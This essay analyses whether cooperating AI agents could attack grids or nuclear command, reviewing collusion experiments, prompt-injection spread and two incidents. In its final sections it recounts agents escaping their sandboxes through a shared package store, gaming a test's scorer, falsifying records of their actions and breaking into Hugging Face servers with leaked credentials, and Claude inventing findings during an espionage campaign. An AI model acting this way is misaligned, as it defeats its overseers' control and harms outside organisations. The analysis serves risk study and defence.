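# Cooperative attacks by AI systems on critical infrastructure and nuclear command

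## The claim and the background needed to judge it

In a cooperative attack by AI systems, several systems share information, divide the work or coordinate the timing of their actions to attack computer networks or the machinery those networks run. Some researchers warn that AI systems could attack power grids, military networks or other critical systems in this way, and that such an attack could help start a nuclear war. The general press has now taken up the nuclear warning, which the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) put first in a list of doomsday scenarios. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, dismissed such scenarios as "sci-fi". Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he thought the industry was acting irresponsibly, conceded that he found it "very difficult to convey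 specific scenarios".

Coxon's difficulty is a real one. "AI could start a nuclear war" packs several separate events into one sentence, and it is easy to quote evidence about one of them as if it settled the rest. Taken apart, the claim about cooperative attacks is a chain of four links:

1. Several AI systems act jointly.
2. They get into systems that their owners have protected against intruders.
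3. The intrusion affects a nuclear decision, or another system whose failure would do great harm, such as a power grid.
4. The people and safeguards that should stop this fail to do so.

The chance of the whole is the product of the chances of the links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened:

P(catastrophe) = P(joint action) × P(break-in, given joint action) × P(harmful effect, given both) × P(safeguards fail, given all three)

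If each of the four factors were one half, their product would be one in sixteen. A product this small can be falsely reassuring. The factors are correlated, since a group of agents skilled enough to enter a guarded military network is probably also good at evading the people who watch it. The product also covers only a single attempt, and software can make many.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security paid for by the Future of Life Institute, uses a coarser formula from national security practice, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. The report adds that poor oversight can itself create a new attacker if it causes people to lose control of a powerful AI system. This complication also applies to the four links.

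### AI agents and three meanings of "linked"

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. It reads its instructions, picks an action, receives the result and picks the next, until it finishes or someone stops it. Each running copy of the model is an instance. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the huge cost of training one system over millions of instances. Groups of agents are therefore cheap to assemble once one good agent exists.

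People who talk of AI systems "linking up" can mean three quite different things.

A human attacker can run AI agents as a team by choosing the target and setting up a coordinator, an agent that assigns tasks to the others. The agents then cooperate because the attacker's software is designed that way, and the open question is how well the team performs.

One developer's agents, started for some other purpose, can also find a way to exchange messages and begin working together on something nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

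Systems with different owners can also combine. To do so, agents built by rival companies, running on separate computers under separate monitoring, would have to find one another, agree on a common aim and keep to it.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A criminal who directs a capable team of agents shows that agents can carry out joint work, but not that they would start it themselves. Copies of one model work together under unusually favourable conditions because they have the same training and often the same infrastructure. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory (the study of rational choice) that similar agents may cooperate even without exchanging messages. An agent that faces a near-copy of itself may cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. The argument weakens as the systems grow less alike. A single developer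 can also, in principle, shut down all of its own instances at once, but no company can do that to a group of models from different developers.

The reverse inference also fails. Even if agents with different owners never worked together, a human attacker could still direct a thousand instances of one model against a power company.

### Warning, decision and launch

The nuclear version of the claim concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) defines NC3 as the warning, communication and weapon systems, and the analysts, decision-makers and operators, that a state relies on to order and carry out nuclear strikes and to prevent unauthorised ones. It includes satellites, early-warning radars, command centres, communication links and launch control centres.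 NC3 differs between countries. Britain has nuclear weapons only at sea, and its NC3 supports no conventional operations, while China has land- and sea-based weapons with both nuclear and conventional uses.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds a distinction from US doctrine. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations; NC3 is the means of exercising it, from buildings and radios to procedures and people. The doctrine lists five functions:

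- force management, which covers the assignment, training and upkeep of forces
- planning
- situation monitoring
- decision-making
- force direction, which turns a decision into orders to execute, stop or disable

Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. He complains that even the fullest official descriptions leave out a "staggering" number of other networks, sensors and platforms that feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise. An attacker might therefore disrupt a nuclear decision through a system that isn't labeled as nuclear.

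In a missile attack on the United States, monitoring, decision and force direction would follow one another quickly. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the launches. Officers treat the attack as real only after radars also detect the missiles, a rule called dual phenomenology. They assess the attack and brief the president and senior advisers in an emergency conference. The president, who alone has the authority to order a nuclear strike, would normally choose among plans the military had already prepared. The crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers receive the coded order, check that it is genuine and carry it out.

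An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine can take much less. Geist and Lohn (2018) assumed ten minutes for a submarine-launched Trident in one calculation in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper for the US research institute RAND. Detection, confirmation and the conference use up part of that time. Shanahan writes that leaders may have "mere minutes" to decide if they mean to fire before the enemy missiles land, which strategists call launch under attack. In slower crises they may have days or weeks.

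Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation that the victim of a first strike could still hit back. A state that doubts this, because it thinks the enemy can find and destroy its weapons, has a reason to decide in minutes and fire them while they still exist. Geist and Lohn call this a "use it or lose it" situation and illustrate it with missiles on mobile launchers, which Russia and China rely on because they are hard to find. In RAND's model of an attack on such a launcher, even an attacker with a good fix on its position would need three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time to cover it, because the launcher keeps moving. One or two accurate cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough. The opportunity would last only minutes, so both sides would feel pressure to move first.

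Geist and Lohn stress that the fear can have this effect whether or not it is justified. An AI system that tracks launchers only fairly well, or that the other side only believes works, can be enough. They also describe a tension that no technology removes. The threat of massive automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack, but in a tense crisis, when states move forces around to send signals and accidents are more likely, the same arrangement is "a recipe for disaster". An intruder in a warning or communication network could produce a similar fear without threatening any missiles, if leaders concluded they were about to lose the ability to give orders.

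### Who has made the claim, and in what form

The full chain draws on two lines of research that for years had little to do with each other. Nuclear strategists studied what AI would do to deterrence, while computer scientists studied what happens when many AI systems interact.

Geist and Lohn, who are among the strategists, report on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry, who looked ahead to 2040. Geist and Lohn sorted their opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought that the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought that AI might be able to do these tasks, or might only appear able to, and wanted it kept out of nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an adversary could trick an AI system, which might make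 matters better or worse depending on who did the tricking. Overall, the participants agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine deterrence by 2040.

That is an early expert warning, but it is weak evidence for cooperative attacks. The participants set aside what the paper calls the "Hollywood nightmare" of malevolent AI systems that try to destroy humanity with nuclear weapons. They worried about better tracking of missile launchers and about bad advice to leaders, neither of which requires AI agents to attack anything. The workshops also collected opinions rather than data, and the paper acknowledges that they probably included too few Complacents, because the AI researchers who attended were more interested in safety than most of their colleagues.

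Maas and colleagues widened the list to six ways in which AI could raise nuclear risk:

- A state hands nuclear decisions, such as launch authority or the choice of targets, to an AI system.
- AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders believe that it will, and they decide in haste.
- AI fails in systems around NC3, such as electrical grids or intelligence computers, and the failure spreads.
- AI-made falsehoods corrupt the information that leaders rely on.
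- Attackers use AI to break into NC3.
- Military AI elsewhere upsets the balance, for instance through naval drones that track submarines.

Only the break-in to NC3 closely matches the claim examined here, although an attack on a power grid could set off the kind of spreading failure the paper describes. The paper calls its scenarios hypothetical. It found few states seriously interested in automating nuclear command, and no evidence, as of 2023, that states were systematically deploying AI-enabled cyberweapons. Its lasting contribution is a vocabulary for describing escalation, partly borrowed from the strategist James Johnson. A state may escalate intentionally, to gain an advantage, inadvertently, because it has wrong information, or accidentally, when people and machines fail together and nobody makes a proper decision. In catalytic escalation, a third party's malicious act starts a conflict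 between two others.

Later in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a shorter list of problems in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023). The list has four items: AI inside nuclear command, AI-improved surveillance of hidden weapons, cyberattacks on arsenals and command systems, and AI-made disinformation. Chaudhry and Klein are more specific about cyberattacks than Maas and colleagues. They expect AI to help attackers exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could repair them) and to deceive or blackmail people in the chain of command. They also describe "artificial escalation", in which rival states' AI systems react to each other's moves in a loop that human judgment no longer interrupts. These systems are also linked, but they are opponents and cause harm without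 any common purpose. Chaudhry and Klein argue mostly from plausibility. They cite a BBC News article about trust in machines to support their claim that officers would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that reported a missile launch.

The idea that AI systems might act together comes from the claim's other source, research on how groups of AI systems fail. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate although people do not want them to. Under security, they describe swarm attacks, which rely on large numbers of agents, and heterogeneous attacks, in which agents with different abilities or weaker safeguards each contribute something the others lack. Nuclear strategists had said little about either. But Hammond and colleagues discuss military escalation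 separately, in terms of AI in command systems and AI advisers, and do not connect it to swarms. Miscoordination also counts against the claim, since agents with the same goal may still fail to work together.

In a February 2025 footnote, they acknowledged that they knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had developed goals or abilities of its own, and no case at all that posed an obvious risk. Since the Hugging Face attack, the footnote is no longer a good reason to dismiss the possibility that one developer's agents will act together without being told to. The attack is not an example of agents with different owners doing so.

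The two lines of work have recently begun to overlap. Shanahan lists AI agents among his four main worries about nuclear operations because they can act across networks without direct human intervention. In September 2025, however, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports on a dialogue between experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. The experts warned that an AI cyberattack that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either country only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's NC3. Neither government has formally adopted the proposal.

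### Four routes to a nuclear decision

These writings describe four ways AI systems might affect a nuclear decision. Attackers might seize the systems that launch nuclear weapons. They might corrupt a state's warning system, or alarm its operators by breaking into it, so that the state believes it is under attack. They might provoke two states from outside until one strikes the other, which strategists call catalytic war. Or AI systems might mislead the leaders they advise.

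The routes depend on the four links to very different degrees. A group of agents trying to seize launch systems would need every link to hold, against defences so strict that RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons. An intruder might alarm the operators of a warning system just by being noticed in a sensitive place at a tense moment. An outside provocation might not require any intrusion into NC3 if forged messages were convincing enough.

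An AI system can give misleading advice without cooperating with other systems or breaking into anything. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could help to bring about a nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots of human judgment, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. They may well be right, but this danger would exist even if AI agents never cooperated, so evidence for it doesn't support the claim that agents will attack together.

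## How separate AI agents come to act as one attacker

To act as one attacker, AI agents need a way to communicate, compatible aims, a division of the work, a way to check one another's results and a memory that outlasts any single agent. If agents attacking the same organisation cannot learn what the others have found, each has to carry out the whole attack alone.

A channel is any place where one agent can write and another can read. Developers now build such channels on purpose. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points to two published standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which help agents find and use tools and one another's skills. Agents can also improvise a channel, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 with a message board that nobody had approved.

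Agents can act as one attacker even if their aims differ, as long as those aims are compatible. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may coordinate by deliberately cooperating or through something like a market, where one agent buys a skill it lacks from another. The seller doesn't have to share the buyer's purpose, or even know it. Human attackers can exploit this by splitting an operation into tasks that each look harmless, as the operators did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

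*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a coordinator passes subtasks to specialised agents that share a short-term memory and draw on common tools and long-term storage. The survey also reports an argument for specialisation in cyber defence, which is that an agent confined to one stage has fewer actions to choose from and is easier to train. The same should hold for attackers. A group can also work without a coordinator if each agent watches what its peers are doing and picks something useful to add. Such a group duplicates more work, but no single agent's bad plan can misdirect all the others, and removing any one agent doesn't stop the attack.

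How well agents can check results depends on the task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents do best at software engineering because a program can test the output and errors surface quickly. In long-range planning, nothing shows whether a plan was the best one, and early errors compound over every later step. An attack involves both kinds of task. An agent can test whether a password works, but it may have no good way to tell whether the defenders have noticed it.

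Shared memory matters because a single agent may not last for the whole attack. It may finish its task, reach the limit on how much text it can process at once, or lose its access when defenders find it. If its discoveries are saved in a shared store, another agent can continue from there, even after defenders remove the first.

### A ten-step attack

A small calculation shows how much sharing could be worth. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real attack. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that an agent succeeds at each with probability 0.5. One agent with one try at each step finishes with probability

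0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

Ten agents that work apart each have this small chance, so the probability that at least one finishes is

1 − (1 − 0.5^10)^10 ≈ 1%

Now let the ten share every solved step. The group gets past a step unless all ten agents fail at it, so the probability that it finishes is

(1 − 0.5^10)^10 ≈ 99%

The agents are no more skilled than before. When they work separately, an agent that solves the first nine steps and fails at the tenth can't pass its progress on to the others. A single agent would also reach 99% if it could save its progress and try each step ten times, as long as its tries were independent and nobody interrupted it. The group's advantage over this single agent is that it can make its tries at the same time.

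No real attack would meet all of these assumptions. The table changes them and shows what happens to the group's 99%.

| Change to the group that shares its results | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Each step has a 20% chance of being one at which all ten agents succeed or fail together | (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.5^10))^10 | 35% |
| The same, with a 50% chance | (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^10))^10 | 6% |
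| At each step there is a 5% chance that the group accepts a false result, which ruins the attack | (0.95 × (1 − 0.5^10))^10 | 59% |
| Each try has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, and all ten agents try every step | 0.99^100 × (1 − 0.5^10)^10 | 36% |
| The same alarm, but the agents take turns and stop trying a step once one succeeds | (0.495 × (1 − 0.495^10) / 0.505)^10 | 81% |

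False results do so much damage because the agents share them too. If a second agent re-tested each claim and caught nine false results in ten, the 59% would rise to about 94%. The last two rows show that agents that all attempt a step at once save time but make far more noise than agents that take turns. To take turns, the agents have to coordinate by keeping track of one another.

### Copies of one model

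Correlated failure is the most damaging change in the table, and the one to expect from copies of a single model. Copies also have advantages as partners. Because they share the same training, they tend to draw the same inferences from the same evidence and can easily follow each other's notes. Tomašev and colleagues expect less conflict of aims within a group of copies. They add that AI agents exchange information much faster than people do, and that a coordinator can in principle deal with every member directly, without middle managers.

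The same training also gives copies the same blind spots. If a model misreads a certain kind of error message, a hundred copies will probably misread it, and a copy assigned to check the work may approve the mistake. Copies don't always make the same mistakes, because language models choose their words partly at random. An attacker can reduce shared mistakes further by mixing models, but different models don't work together as easily as copies do.

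Similar agents can also get in each other's way. Two copies choosing from the same task list may pick the same task, so they need a rule or message to break the tie.

### Experiments on collusion

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, compared groups of AI agents with and without a leader. They simulated a social network in which 900 agents acted as ordinary users and a malicious group of 100 had instructions to spread misinformation as widely as they could. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the centralised version, a leader watched the group's progress and broadcast tasks to the members. In the decentralised version, each malicious agent could recognise its fellow members' posts and decided for itself whether to support them. A second simulation used an online marketplace, where the group tried to increase the sales of dishonest sellers.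 The researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

The decentralised groups did more harm in both settings. The researchers measured harm by ordinary users' reactions to the malicious posts and by the dishonest sellers' sales and profits. Ren and colleagues think leaderless agents tried more varied tactics, while agents under a leader converged on the same behaviour. The researchers also varied the size of the malicious group while keeping its total activity constant. A single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation. Groups of more than ten increased it significantly, although beyond a certain size each extra agent added less.

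The agents also shared memory by regularly writing notes on what had and hadn't worked, which their partners could read. Groups did less harm and adapted less well when the researchers took the partners' notes away. In another test, a detector built on GPT-4 periodically banned agents that it classified as malicious. The remaining agents could see which agents had been banned and what those agents had recently done, and they began to imitate ordinary users. The detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that flagged nobody would have scored 90% on the original population.

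Ren and colleagues conclude that traditional countermeasures fail because the agents adapt, but warnings partly worked in their own experiments. When they put a warning on every malicious post halfway through, the misinformation spread more slowly, even though the agents responded by writing many new posts. Warnings on the dishonest sellers' products stopped the sellers' profits from growing. These warnings were perfectly accurate, which no real platform could achieve.

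The advantage of leaderless groups in spreading misinformation may not extend to breaking into networks. Misinformation campaigns benefit from volume and variety, and an unpopular post does little harm to the next one. The steps of an intrusion depend on each other, and a clumsy attempt can alert the defenders. A small model may also make a poor leader, which could explain part of the gap between leaderless groups and those with a leader.

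Since the malicious agents got their aim from their instructions, the experiment also can't show whether agents would start to collude on their own. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such collusion in teams of agents with a cooperative task, such as allocating software jobs or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. They opened a private channel between two randomly chosen members of a team, without hinting that they should use it against the others. They compared this team with an identical one that had only a public channel, testing 19 models with ten random set-ups each.

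They measured collusion in two ways. The first was the pair's advantage, which compares how far the two agents and the rest of the team each fell short of the best results they could have achieved. For the second, another language model scored the messages from 0 to 5 by how collusive they looked.

The pair gained an advantage in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce, and the average gain of 0.31 was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). However, the average collusion score of the messages rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). When the researchers instead told the pair to maximise its joint reward, it gained an advantage in 15 of the 19 models. The collusion score rose by at least one point in 15 models with this instruction, compared with 2 without it.

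Half a point is a small difference on this scale. In the scale's simplest version, a score of 2 still means coordination that could be normal cooperation. The paper's example of uninstructed collusion is a message in which one agent claims a task and suggests that its partner avoid duplicating it, as a good colleague would. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a significant advantage over 50 runs, but they had selected it because its earlier result was high. Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones.

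Many agents in the experiments also colluded badly. Some planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't help them, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Agents based on the model Kimi K2 missed better available actions, even when they could move first. In other runs, colluders tried to sway the rest of the team by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, they ended up more than two and a half times as far from their best result as colluders who didn't try this, because they went after the same task and collided.

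A colluder's position in the team often mattered more than its skill at deception. In the hospital task, pairs told to sabotage the team at their own expense did the most damage when one of them controlled the shared supplies. Pairs of ordinary departments had fewer ways to do harm. An attacker may therefore achieve more by compromising one well-placed agent than by compromising several others.

These results are modest evidence that agents will collude without being told to, and much weaker evidence than the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the teams in *COLOSSEUM* used a single model, so the experiments, like that attack, provide little evidence about agents from rival companies.

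### How instructions spread between agents

An agent can also join an attack without agreeing to anything. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as text, so it may follow a sentence planted in a web page or an email as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Agents in a group can then pass the planted instruction to each other. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agent security, lists the "viral infection" of harmful instructions among the dangers that arise when agents form networks.

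The planted instruction spreads like a computer worm, except that it is written in ordinary language instead of code. An agent reads the instruction, obeys it, and copies it into a message, a document or a shared memory, where other agents read it and do the same. An instruction stored in memory can also pass the safety filters that check each new input and then take effect in a later task.

The infection grows if each infected agent infects more than one other agent on average. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an infected agent's output reaches ten others. If each has a 5% chance of obeying it, the average is 0.5 and the infection dies out. At 30%, the average is 3 and the infection grows until it runs out of vulnerable agents. A defence that keeps the average below one will therefore stop the spread even if it misses some infections. This is harder when the agents are copies of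 one model, because an instruction that fools one of them will probably fool most of the others.

Nakamura and colleagues measured how a false claim spreads among agents, which is far milder than agents obeying an order to attack. Some members of a team that was scheduling meetings kept repeating that one colleague was away all week. The others' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars, but the team's results suffered less than that rise would suggest. When each liar instead spread a claim about a different colleague, agents in well-connected networks could check with their neighbours and often rejected the lies, yet the team's results suffered more than when all the liars told the same story.

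Infection, in which an instruction spreads from one agent to another, matters most for agents with different owners, because they can then act together without having to find one another or agree on an aim. It also makes the attack harder to stop. No central authority governs agents on the open internet, as Reid and colleagues point out, so an instruction can survive in other agents after any one owner has shut down its own agents.

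### Abilities that no member has

The sharing group in the ten-step calculation only made better use of what each agent could already do. A group may also have abilities that none of its members has. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of the agents involved could produce alone. A coordinator asks one agent to search for company filings, a second to extract the figures, and a third to write and run code that analyses them, and then assembles the results.

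From such cases, Tomašev and colleagues develop the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that it will arrive as a single model, which its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it might instead first appear as a network of less general agents that pass each task to whichever member does it best. Their reasons are mostly economic. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper, specialised agents and software to connect them. An improved coordinator might then suddenly increase what the network can do, and agents that find and hire one another directly might not need a coordinator. Humans could also supply missing abilities, for example by doing physical work for a network that sets its own objectives.

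People might not notice at first that separate agents have begun to act as one attacker, because no single model would have crossed a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

This hypothesis has no experimental evidence behind it, and Tomašev and colleagues present it as a claim about future networks. They add that if connecting agents to a business remains costly, the networks will stay sparse and general abilities will take longer to emerge. The progress of single models also weakens the case somewhat, because an agent that can do more alone has less need of a patchwork. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed only software tasks of less than three hours. By May 2026, METR, an organisation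 that tests AI systems, put one model at 16 hours or more.

A cooperative attack doesn't require general intelligence. It is enough that one agent can enter a network and another understands the equipment connected to it, even if neither could do the other's part.

### Why agents might not combine

Tomašev and colleagues cite the engineer Eric Drexler as a forerunner. In 2019 he described a future in which advanced abilities come from many AI services with limited tasks. He drew a more reassuring conclusion, arguing that systems with different training, information and tasks have little reason to combine against the people who use them. A system whose only task is to find faults in a plan, for example, gains nothing by helping the planner to cheat. Developers can also deliberately keep their systems different and compare their answers, so a conspiracy would need the cooperation of every system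 that might expose it.

Free-riding and mistrust support Drexler's argument. In the ten-step calculation, five agents that share their results finish with probability 73%, nine with 98% and ten with 99%, so the tenth agent adds about one percentage point. If it had its own interests and taking part risked discovery, it would do better to let the other nine do the work. The others might reason the same way. Agents with different owners also have no easy way to know whether a stranger's report is true, or whether the stranger is a defender's decoy.

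These obstacles are much weaker among copies of one model, which have little of the diversity that Drexler relied on. If the copies all pursue the same result, none of them gains by leaving the work to the others. The obstacles also do not protect against a human attacker who gives the agents their goal, or an injected instruction that replaces it.

Rivals can also collude when each profits. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) cites scandals over pricing algorithms and experiments in which interacting AI agents behaved unlawfully without anyone intending it. Such examples show that competition between owners is not a sufficient safeguard. But sellers who keep prices high profit repeatedly and can watch each other's prices. It is harder to see what a rival company's customer-service agent would gain from attacking a power grid. Drexler's objection therefore remains strong against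 the idea of a spontaneous alliance between agents from different companies.

Defenders can try to preserve the mistrust by auditing the private channel or checking agents' claims against independent information. Nakamura and colleagues tested both methods, and each significantly reduced collusion or the spread of false claims.

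## Two attacks on real organisations by groups of AI agents

In 2025, human operators used groups of AI agents to spy on companies and governments. In July 2026, a much larger group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack anyone. The first case is evidence about agents as a tool, and the second about what agents may do together without orders.

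### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and closed accounts as it found them.

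The operators had built software in which Claude coordinated each attack by splitting it into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and giving them to other instances of Claude. The jobs looked harmless, and the operators hid their purpose by telling Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Most of the programs that Claude used for scanning and password cracking were standard open-source tools, and the operators put their own work into connecting them to Claude.

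Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and had to approve the step from exploring a network to attacking it. They also decided whether Claude could use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

The percentage depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was about 3 to 5%. But the attack would have stopped without the operator's approval, so the time spent understates how much it depended on people.

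Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

There are reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's account. It names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, without explaining what counts as a unit of work. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so the operators may have done more by other means. Anthropic also sells Claude and recommends in the same report that security teams use AI for defence, so it has some interest in making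 the technology look powerful. However, it also admits that Claude invented results, which makes the technology look less powerful.

Even with these doubts, the campaign is good evidence that a capable attacker can run agents as a team against many targets at once.

### From impossible tasks to a message board

Most of the detail about the Hugging Face attack comes from two reports that appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. The other is by two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down before acting.

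The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't give access to the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the targets. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model.

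OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Each had its own sandbox and was not supposed to have contact with the others. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, and agents with impossible tasks began to search it for a way to cheat. One of them found it could create folders there. About seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible, it wrote a request for help in a folder name, where other agents could read it.

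That was late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Nobody told the agents to do this, but their training had prepared them for it. In May, an agent in training had left a note in the same store asking for a missing file, and others had found the note and added their own. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to unapproved channels. It later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

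OpenAI had several chances to notice. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package store. The next day, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the store collapsed under the agents' traffic. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the old messages, and closed the weaknesses it had found. The people in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents set up a new message board within two days.

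### Coordinators and volunteers

Within hours, the agents on the new board had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking into its target. But the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and disqualify answers they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags.

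About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became a coordinator. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator.

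Its main projects were to replace the target programs with easier ones, learn how the scorer worked, and falsify the records of the agents' own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified these records in small tests.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures, which let a reader verify who had sent a message.

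Some projects required agents to put their own results at risk. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished, so no agent could watch it run. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. An agent that did this could spoil its own score, and would no longer be running when the report arrived. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers whose budgets were nearly used up. On 11 July, after several failures, one volunteer's program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, which no agent could have learned alone.

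Other volunteers lost their runs and achieved little or nothing. One agreed to try to force a restart of its computing environment and never reported back, and the others warned each other not to repeat the attempt. Recruiters sometimes pressured hesitant agents by telling them that they had already ruined their own chances, while the experiment could help hundreds of others.

Many volunteers thought they had nothing left to lose, because they had seen the flag by an illegitimate route and expected the imagined scorer to disqualify them for it. One wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agents' willingness to make sacrifices was real but limited. The agent that had first suggested the reporting program removed its own copy minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

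### The break-in

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 9 July, the board's founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face of records of another AI model working on a similar test. The founder asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, an agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board.

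Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files, including more credentials. Another agent did the same and published instructions. Hundreds of agents then stopped working on their other projects and joined the attack. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of several coordinators that assigned parts of the attack to different agents.

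OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines. They got from a single server to several such groups in less than 13 hours.

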